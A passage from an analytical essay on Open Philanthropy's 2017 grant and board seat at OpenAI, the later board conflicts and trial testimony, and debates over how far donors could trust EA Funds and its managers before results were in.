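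Seven former OpenAI leaders, including Dario and Daniela Amodei, founded a competitor, Anthropic, and Musk then founded another, xAI, in 2023. OpenAI therefore did help produce new competitors. Hoffman had worried about published research, but these competitors came from people leaving. The grant did not create Musk's or Dario Amodei's connection to OpenAI, since Musk had co-founded it and Amodei already worked there when Open Philanthropy made the grant.

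OpenAI also became less open. According to KTVU, its lawyer said in closing arguments that OpenAI had dropped open source from its stated mission in 2022 to avoid speeding up competitors. Open Philanthropy had thought such secrecy might prove necessary, but there is no public evidence that Karnofsky caused the change.

### Was $30 million a lot of money to OpenAI?

The $30 million grant was only 3% of the $1 billion that donors had pledged to OpenAI, so some people thought the board seat was cheap. Hoffman (2017) disagreed in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, arguing that if OpenAI had not asked for enough money to matter, it must have wanted something else, which he thought was Open Philanthropy's public support.

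A commenter named Kelsey replied that pledged money is not the same as money already received, so $30 million might be a much larger share of what OpenAI could actually spend. Hoffman answered that this only changed the problem, because the grant would then be substantially expanding an organisation that he thought made AI more dangerous.

Later figures show that Kelsey was right about the pledges. OpenAI (2024) reported that its non-profit had raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors. Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026) reports that Musk testified he had given $38 million. The $1 billion figure was partly for publicity. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that Altman had planned to announce $100 million until Musk wrote that the figure should be $1 billion.

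| Sum for comparison | Amount | Grant money as a percentage of it |
|---|---|---|
| Pledges announced in 2015 | $1 billion | 3% |
| Donations OpenAI later reported | About $135 million | 22% |
| Musk's cash donations | $38 million | 79% |
| Money OpenAI raised in 2018 | Just under $50 million | 20%, counting one year's $10 million |

The grant became more important to OpenAI in May 2017, two months after Open Philanthropy announced it, when Musk stopped his quarterly donations of $5 million. Open Philanthropy's $10 million a year was half of what Musk had been giving. Altman testified that OpenAI had "an extremely short runway of cash", and The Verge's *Musk suspended his quarterly donations in 2017* reports that OpenAI raised only about half of its $100 million goal for 2018.

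Hoffman's inference from the low price therefore fails, but his other objection becomes more serious. If OpenAI was harmful, a grant of this size could have helped it do more harm. Dustin Moskovitz, whose foundation supplied the money, answered this objection in comments on the EA Forum. He put the probability that OpenAI would not have started without the grant at "effectively 0%". After looking back at messages from 2016 and talking to Karnofsky, he thought that without it OpenAI would most likely have raised money and created its for-profit company sooner, though the other early funders might have given more instead. He hoped the grant had slowed OpenAI down.

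Moskovitz was clearly right that the grant did not create OpenAI, which had launched in 2015. Without the grant, OpenAI could also plausibly have turned to investors sooner, since its founders were already discussing a for-profit subsidiary in 2017. The original donors seem less likely to have covered the gap. Moskovitz wrote that OpenAI could in theory have drawn on their pledges of up to $1 billion, but Musk was withdrawing and the 2018 fundraising fell far short. Without the grant, OpenAI might have spent less for a year or two, or found investors and grown faster. The grant's direct effect on OpenAI's size probably faded after 2019, when Microsoft invested $1 billion.

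The money mattered, but the grant may also have served as an endorsement. Aceso Under Glass, who had also disputed Hoffman's main essay, doubted that OpenAI needed one, because it had famous founders and was already hiring the people it wanted. Hoffman argued that in a year, newcomers looking for a way to help with AI safety would see OpenAI among Open Philanthropy's safety grants and take that as approval. Some defenders of the grant later named this as its main possible harm, since effective altruists who went to work at OpenAI may have advanced its research by far more than $30 million could. But nobody has shown how many of them would have joined without the grant.

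### What did Karnofsky do with the seat?

Karnofsky defended the grant in January 2023 in Patel's *Holden Karnofsky — History's most important century*, an interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast. He agreed that faster AI progress is bad in that it leaves less time to prepare. But he did not accept that OpenAI was a negative force, and thought it cared more about the risks than the company that would probably have taken its place. He also said that judging the grant was separate from judging OpenAI, because much of the grant's purpose was to take part in early decisions. He did not name any decision that his presence had changed.

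Moskovitz was only slightly more specific, writing that Karnofsky had been "holding space for safety and governance concerns" and encouraging OpenAI's leaders to spend time on them. He was not sure what anyone could legally disclose, and added that it is hard to establish what difference one director makes. Another forum commenter remembered hearing from an Open Philanthropy researcher that the seat had led to good changes, which she could not describe because of a non-disclosure agreement.

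The promised reviews could have helped, but in April 2024, four years after the three-year term ended, the grant page still mentioned no completed review. Moskovitz did not refer to one either when the forum discussed how Open Philanthropy had used the seat. Open Philanthropy may have done the yearly reviews privately, since it had called them informal. It had planned the deeper review to help decide whether to renew the grant, so it may have dropped that review if it never considered renewing.

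Open Philanthropy had, however, listed the questions it meant to ask. One was whether OpenAI would still be among the few leading AI research groups. It is, and investors valued it at $852 billion by the time of the 2026 trial. Open Philanthropy deserves credit for this forecast, which it made more than five years before ChatGPT, when some of Hoffman's readers saw OpenAI as one lab among many. But the forecast does not justify the grant by itself, because the more important OpenAI was going to be, the more it mattered both to influence it well and to avoid making it more dangerous.

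Open Philanthropy also planned to ask whether the partnership had made a concrete difference to what OpenAI did. Nine years later, the only public evidence is general assurances from Karnofsky and Moskovitz. Open Philanthropy planned to ask, too, how closely it agreed with OpenAI's leaders about the risks, and later conflicts on the board are relevant to that question.

### The board after Karnofsky

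Karnofsky left the board in 2021, citing a possible conflict of interest because Daniela Amodei, by then his wife, had co-founded Anthropic. Helen Toner, a former Open Philanthropy research analyst, joined that year. Open Philanthropy's published terms gave it no right to choose his successor, and how much Karnofsky influenced the choice is a matter of speculation.

In November 2023 the board, including Toner, fired Altman, saying he "was not consistently candid in his communications". He returned within days after staff protested, and Toner and another director, Tasha McCauley, left the board. At the 2026 trial, former directors testified that they had removed Altman over concerns about his "honesty, candor and resistance to board oversight", according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Altman denied trying to deceive them and called the episode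 a breakdown of trust.

Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, testified that Altman had told her the legal team had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety board. She said he was not telling the truth (Dupré 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury*). Directors need accurate information of this kind to oversee safety. If Murati and the former directors are right, a board seat gave much less oversight in 2023 than Open Philanthropy had hoped for in 2017. Their evidence is of little use in judging Karnofsky's own years on the board. Zico Kolter, an AI safety researcher who joined the board in 2024, testified that in his experience OpenAI did not put profit before safety.

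*OpenAI* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2025), a commentary on testimony by OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, reports that Sutskever wrote a 52-page memo to get Altman fired. It quotes a commentator who concluded that Sutskever and Murati led the effort and that effective altruism played a minor role, so Altman's dismissal should not be treated as a result of the grant either.

In October 2025 OpenAI finished converting into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, and removed the cap on investors' profits. Its lawyers say the non-profit still controls the company and holds about $200 billion in assets. Open Philanthropy funded OpenAI when it was a non-profit, but published no condition requiring it to remain one. Musk argued in court that the conversion betrayed OpenAI's charitable purpose. The jury found in May 2026 that he had sued too late, and the judge accepted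 its verdict, so the case did not settle whether he was right.

### The argument on LessWrong in 2024

In 2024 Stephen Fowler argued on LessWrong that OpenAI was failing to put safety first and that this had always been the likely outcome, because organisations rarely turn down huge profits and power. He concluded that nobody involved in recommending the grant, including Karnofsky and Christiano, should make decisions about AI safety again.

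Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied that Open Philanthropy had made the grant for the partnership, not to speed up OpenAI, so showing that OpenAI was bad would not be enough to show that the grant was bad. Another reader pointed out that Open Philanthropy had also expected general support to be "likely beneficial on its own".

Fowler answered that the partnership had failed too, because the board had been unable to keep Altman out. He also did not think the money was trivial. He cited a figure that implies OpenAI spent about $32 million in 2017, so one year's instalment would have covered almost a third of its costs. Shlegeris pointed out that when the board fired Altman, prediction markets indicated that he might well stay out. If Altman had stayed out, Fowler would presumably have counted the board's influence as a success, so Altman's return could not prove that the grant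 had been an obvious mistake in 2017.

Others worried that punishing people for bets that turned out badly would discourage worthwhile risks. One critic replied that this bet had been bad from the start. He said he had warned since 2018 that people who joined AI laboratories to influence them would face the wrong incentives and conflicts of interest. Another participant suggested judging leaders by how they had treated opposing views when they made the decision. That is a better test than the outcome, but outsiders don't have a full enough record of the decision to apply it. Open Philanthropy wrote in 2017 that it would be "prohibitively difficult to communicate our full thinking" on why the grant was so large.

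## Can donors reasonably trust a funder before its results are in?

Donors almost always give before anyone can know the results, so they have to trust somebody's judgement. Good Ventures trusted Open Philanthropy's judgement on the OpenAI grant. A few weeks earlier, the Centre for Effective Altruism had launched EA Funds, inviting ordinary donors to trust some of the same people. Hoffman did not object to such trust in principle. When an EA Forum reader asked whether he considered "trust me" arguments invalid or just thought the evidence was missing here, he said the evidence was missing, largely because nobody had made the argument openly.

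### How the funds worked

Donors divided their gifts among four funds, the Centre held the money, and each fund's manager recommended grants for the Centre's trustees to approve. William MacAskill proposed the scheme in *Introducing the EA Funds*. Kerry Vaughan (2017) explained in *EA Funds beta launch* that donors would choose a cause, a choice that depends most on their values, and a specialist would find the best charities that still needed money.

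The Centre published its first figures in *Update on Effective Altruism Funds* (2017), the day before Hoffman's essay.

| Fund | Manager | Donations by 20 April 2017 | First grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global Health and Development | Elie Hassenfeld, GiveWell | $311,562 | Everything to the Against Malaria Foundation |
| Animal Welfare | Lewis Bollard, Open Philanthropy | $161,824 | $10,000 to $30,000 each to nine groups |
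| Long-Term Future | Nick Beckstead, Open Philanthropy | $118,342 | $14,838 to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative |
| EA Community | Nick Beckstead, Open Philanthropy | $74,704 | None yet |

MacAskill wrote that the Centre respected the evaluations of GiveWell and Open Philanthropy more than anyone else's. Their staff also knew what Open Philanthropy planned to fund, so they could fill the gaps it left.

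Vaughan also argued that even the worst case was good. Suppose Open Philanthropy plans to give a charity $100,000, and one of the funds gives the same charity $10,000. Open Philanthropy can then cut its own grant to $90,000 and keep $10,000 for later. The donor has in effect funded Open Philanthropy's "last dollar", the least valuable grant it will ever make. EA Funds' *Why donate to Effective Altruism Funds?* calls this "a very good worst-case-scenario".

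But the worst case is good only if Open Philanthropy's last dollar does good. Vaughan thought that dollar plausibly did more good than a dollar given to GiveWell's top charities, and quoted a guess to that effect that its author called "very tentative, unstable". So the guarantee for people unsure whether to trust Open Philanthropy's staff depended on Open Philanthropy spending its money well. The Centre also admitted in its *Update on Effective Altruism Funds* that it had understated a risk, because Open Philanthropy might not spend its last dollar for decades.

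### What the Centre told donors

Hoffman objected mainly to how the Centre promoted the funds. In his account, the pitch began with the argument that money goes much further in poor countries, and examples of charities that donors could look into. The movement's leaders then used the trust this earned to recommend stranger projects that their friends were running. Finally, they asked donors to trust whomever the leaders trusted. At each step, they asked for the same large share of donors' income but gave donors less to examine.

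Hoffman pointed to the movement's online introduction, which emphasized measurement and used the PlayPump, a playground roundabout meant to pump water, as a warning against charities that merely sound good. Readers who then clicked "Donate Effectively" reached the four funds, two of which amounted to letting Beckstead do what he thought sensible. Hoffman liked Beckstead and agreed that delegating to him was a good idea, but he wanted the Centre to argue for that directly.

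The charge does not fit all four funds. Hassenfeld's fund had received nearly half the money and was going to spend all of its share on malaria nets, as someone moved by global poverty would expect. Beckstead's two funds, which had received just under 30%, are a better example.

In early April, Giving What We Can recommended the funds on its top charities page "as the highest impact option for donors". Hoffman contrasted this with GiveWell, which called its top charities "evidence-backed, thoroughly vetted, underfunded" but did not claim they were the best option. Giving What We Can later added "for most donors", which he welcomed. The Centre conceded much of this in its *Update on Effective Altruism Funds*, writing that Giving What We Can's website had endorsed the funds without linking to the arguments for them and had recommended a project still in a three-month trial.

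Hoffman got another piece of evidence wrong. He originally wrote that 80,000 Hours, an EA careers organisation, had sent him a marketing email calling the funds something like "a more effective way to give", though he warned that he might be misremembering the wording. Rob Wiblin, who wrote the 80,000 Hours newsletter, told him that it had never mentioned the funds. Hoffman removed the claim and apologised. Another reader found a different newsletter that Hoffman might have had in mind, and Hoffman agreed that it was much better than he had remembered. His complaint about Giving What We Can's page did not depend on the email.

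The wording mattered because the Centre was supposed to be testing whether donors wanted the funds. Hoffman argued that aggressive promotion turned this into a test of whether people believed the Centre's assurances. The Centre had said it would judge the trial mainly by recurring donations and feedback, and after seven weeks it decided to continue. By then 403 donors had given $672,925, including $250,000 from one person MacAskill had met. Like GiveWell's figure for money moved, these sums measure trust. Donors were less positive about impact. On a scale of 0 to 10, they gave an average of 7.6 for how likely the funds were to do more good than their alternative, compared with 8.7 on the survey's standard question about recommending the funds. Only 23 people answered the question about impact.

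Hoffman also cited the movement's 2015 conference in San Francisco, where many people had expected to hear about poverty and were surprised by the emphasis on AI. One of the organisers replied that the programme had only one AI panel, which stood out because Elon Musk was on it. The organiser said they had scheduled nothing else at the same time because nobody would have come, and that they had also tried to get Bill Gates. Hoffman answered that the organisers really did care about AI, so a conference reflecting their views was bound to surprise people who knew only the movement's public image. He did not think the balance of the programme was the problem.

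### The Giving What We Can pledge

Alexander Gordon-Brown replied that the pledge had covered effective charities of every kind since December 2014. He said the website still featured poverty because, he believed, the vast majority of members' donations went to poverty charities. If members gave heavily to animal charities and an evaluator as good as GiveWell recommended some, he thought the site should list those just as prominently, even if this put newcomers off.

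Gordon-Brown also described his housemate, who like him worked in finance and gave away much of his income, but who thought AI risk was by far the most important cause. The two could still send newcomers to each other. Because the pledge is long-term, limiting it to poverty would also force people to leave whenever they changed their minds.

Hoffman thought AI risk was a poor fit for small donors. He believed that many of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's major donors had first considered working there and then concluded that it needed their money more than their work. Gordon-Brown was right to find this a weak reason to narrow the pledge, because people can honestly promise a tenth of their income before they settle on a cause. But his defence covers only the pledge and the listing of GiveWell's charities, not telling people who had taken the pledge that their best option was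 to let a fund manager choose for them.

### The case for Nick Beckstead

Vaughan replied to Hoffman on the EA Forum that the Centre had tried to make the case for delegating to Beckstead. The fund pages listed Beckstead's past grants and writings. In the launch post, Vaughan had claimed that Beckstead had a "strong track record" because a fund he managed for private donors was an early backer of organisations such as the Future of Life Institute and Founders Pledge. Hoffman agreed that the launch post and fund pages were clear, and he thought Beckstead's first grant was promising, but he worried about people who came to those pages expecting experiments and audits. He suggested that the Centre pitch the far future directly, by arguing that future people matter, are extremely numerous and get little attention.

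So the Centre had told donors whom they would be trusting, but it had not shown a track record in Hoffman's sense. A commenter under *Introducing the EA Funds* had already pointed this out. The commenter approved of Beckstead's grants, but called the case for giving him unrestricted money "entirely speculative" and asked for evidence that past grants had turned out well. A list of grants shows only what a manager chose. If the recipients are still operating, that shows other funders agreed with him, but not that the recipients reduced any risk.

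Beckstead's first grant went to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, which offers administrative and technical help to researchers. He wrote that it was a sensible idea, that he knew its founder, Andrew Critch, and that he believed Critch could make it work. He had not checked much whether someone else would have funded it, but he expected to be able to judge in a year or two how helpful the grant had been. His explanation is candid, and a donor can disagree with it, but most of it depends on his opinion of Critch, which a stranger cannot assess.

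### Results, reasoning and reputation

One EA Forum reader argued that GiveWell had earned its credibility by publishing its reasoning. The reader thought evidence of good decision-making was enough reason for donors to follow GiveWell's advice, since they could expect to do better than they would by themselves, even if they would need evidence of past impact to know how much good to expect. Hoffman replied that GiveWell had done a public service by making its work easy to audit, but that many people wrongly inferred that it had audited itself. The reader then admitted that it "hadn't even occurred to me to ask" about this.

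Another reader made the same argument on Hoffman's blog. Hoffman replied in 2019 that few people could have been judging GiveWell's reasoning, because they were so often surprised to learn what it had never checked. A later commenter agreed, and thought many had assumed that in a community of smart, careful people, plenty of others must have double-checked.

Published reasoning therefore gives good grounds for trust only to people who read it and can judge it. Everyone else relies on reputation, which Hoffman's argument shows is not a good ground for trust. If each donor gives because earlier donors did, the four-hundredth has no more evidence than the first, even if the total looks impressive.

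The argument does not rule out trusting GiveWell after reading its analysis of malaria nets and finding it careful. But that trust should not extend far beyond similar work, because skill at reading vaccination data is weak evidence that a funder can judge who would improve an AI laboratory. Readers also cannot catch errors in the facts that an analysis starts from. Even a close study of GiveWell's case for chlorine dispensers would not have shown them that the charity's own surveys overstated use, which was discovered only by checking results.

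Good Ventures had better access to Open Philanthropy than any reader did. A commenter on Hoffman's blog pointed out that its founders could question Open Philanthropy's staff whenever they liked, and compared them to diners who first try a restaurant because of its reviews but return because they enjoyed the food. Hoffman answered that diners know whether they liked their meal, while donors who follow a bad recommendation may never find out. The commenter then asked what Open Philanthropy should have done when a billionaire offered a partnership, and whether it should have told him to find someone else. The thread ended there, and the blog's software limits the length of exchanges. Close contact makes Good Ventures' trust more reasonable than Hoffman implied, although it lets the foundation judge people and arguments better than outcomes. Donors to EA Funds had no such access, and the commenter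 agreed that the funds required more trust from them.

The most considered defence of trusting good analysis came years later, in unsigned comments on Hoffman's blog. They give him "heapings of credit" for seeing early that the movement had begun to endorse itself, and they agree that outsiders should at some point wait for results. But they argue that good analysis is hard to fake, so it was reasonable for early readers of GiveWell's blog to want its staff to have more influence.

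The commenter's own example was recruiting for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's secret research programme from 2017 to 2020. The commenter could not assess the research, but had been extremely impressed by the philosophical writing of the institute's co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky. Calling this "a pretty fraught situation", the commenter did not regret it overall, but wished to have been more conscious of deferring. The example also shows how easily trust based on someone's philosophy can extend to technical work, which in this case the commenter was not allowed to see.

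### One funder or many

Another EA Forum reader suggested that concentrating decisions might improve them, because the best decision-makers would end up doing the work full time. Hoffman replied that anyone who believed this should say so openly. The leaders he talked to generally said only that people seemed eager to trust them, so they might as well use that trust.

This was not quite fair to Vaughan, who had openly made a case two months earlier. Small donors each have a reason to wait to see whether others will meet a charity's needs, and they usually commit for only a year. A large fund can promise money for several years, ask charities for more information, and coordinate with the few other funders of its size. Vaughan also listed drawbacks, including fewer points of view and charities that depend on one person's opinion.

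A commenter on *Update on Effective Altruism Funds* who raised money for projects wrote that a single place to apply was convenient, but that if its managers wrongly refused, "there are no other donors to appeal to anymore". Another commenter shared the worry but replied that having fewer funders also had an advantage, since a bad project needs only one willing funder and would be less likely to find one.

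A commenter under *Introducing the EA Funds* worried about the Centre because Beckstead was one of its trustees and was responsible for two or three of the main sources of grants for EA organisations. The Centre therefore had little reason to look for strategies that would not convince him, and he would find it hard to let it run out of money if its projects failed. Hoffman's saying about the billion-dollar debt describes the same problem. Concentrating control over grants magnifies the effects of both good and bad judgement, so checking results matters more.

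### The funds after 2017

Hoffman thought people should complain about a process like this while its results might still be good, because once they were clearly bad it would be too late to recover the lost trust. One of his readers expected the funds to be self-correcting, because managers would report their successes and failures and donors would give less if the funds did badly. A year later, a commenter looked for such reports and found only lists of grants and amounts. When asked by email, the Centre pointed to the same pages. Another reader reasonably answered that some grants need more than a year to show results, but added that the managers could have reported on shorter-term targets.

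Donors to Beckstead's funds did not even have much reasoning to judge. According to *The EA Community and Long-Term Future Funds Lack Transparency and Accountability*, a July 2018 critique, the funds' website showed that each had made only one grant by 15 December 2017. Bollard had commented under one forum post and Hassenfeld had explained his plans under another, but Beckstead had posted no update under either.

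The Centre had wanted no more than half of the managers to be Open Philanthropy staff. Committees later took over every fund except Global Health and Development, which Hassenfeld kept. Vollmer and Deere announced a new round of appointments in *EA Funds has appointed new fund managers* and called the earlier process "somewhat ad hoc". By then, Bollard was one of six people on the animal committee, and Beckstead no longer ran the community fund, now called the EA Infrastructure Fund. These changes partly provided the wider range of judgement that Hoffman had asked for, though the new managers still came largely from within the movement.

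EA Funds separated from the Centre in 2020 and rejoined it in mid-2025. *EA Funds and CEA are merging*, the April 2025 announcement, put EA Funds' turnover at eight figures, although it had only two full-time employees and relied on part-time contractors to make most of its grants. The leaders of both organisations conceded that grantmakers inside the Centre might favour its interests, and that projects competing with the Centre might find it harder to get funding. They ruled out using the funds to pay the Centre's running costs, and said they would consider renaming a fund if its staff or methods changed greatly, so that new managers would not inherit the old ones' reputation.

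Open Philanthropy does not pay for the funds' grants, but in 2025 it paid for their operations and expected to continue through its support for the Centre. A member of the Centre's staff has described Open Philanthropy as by far the largest funder of EA community building. The Centre wants more of its money to come from other sources. *Building sustainable momentum*, its February 2026 progress report, presents the merger and the hiring of a new director, Loic Watine, as groundwork for that. In April 2026 EA Funds was still looking for someone to lead the Infrastructure Fund, as part of a plan to give each fund a full-time head.
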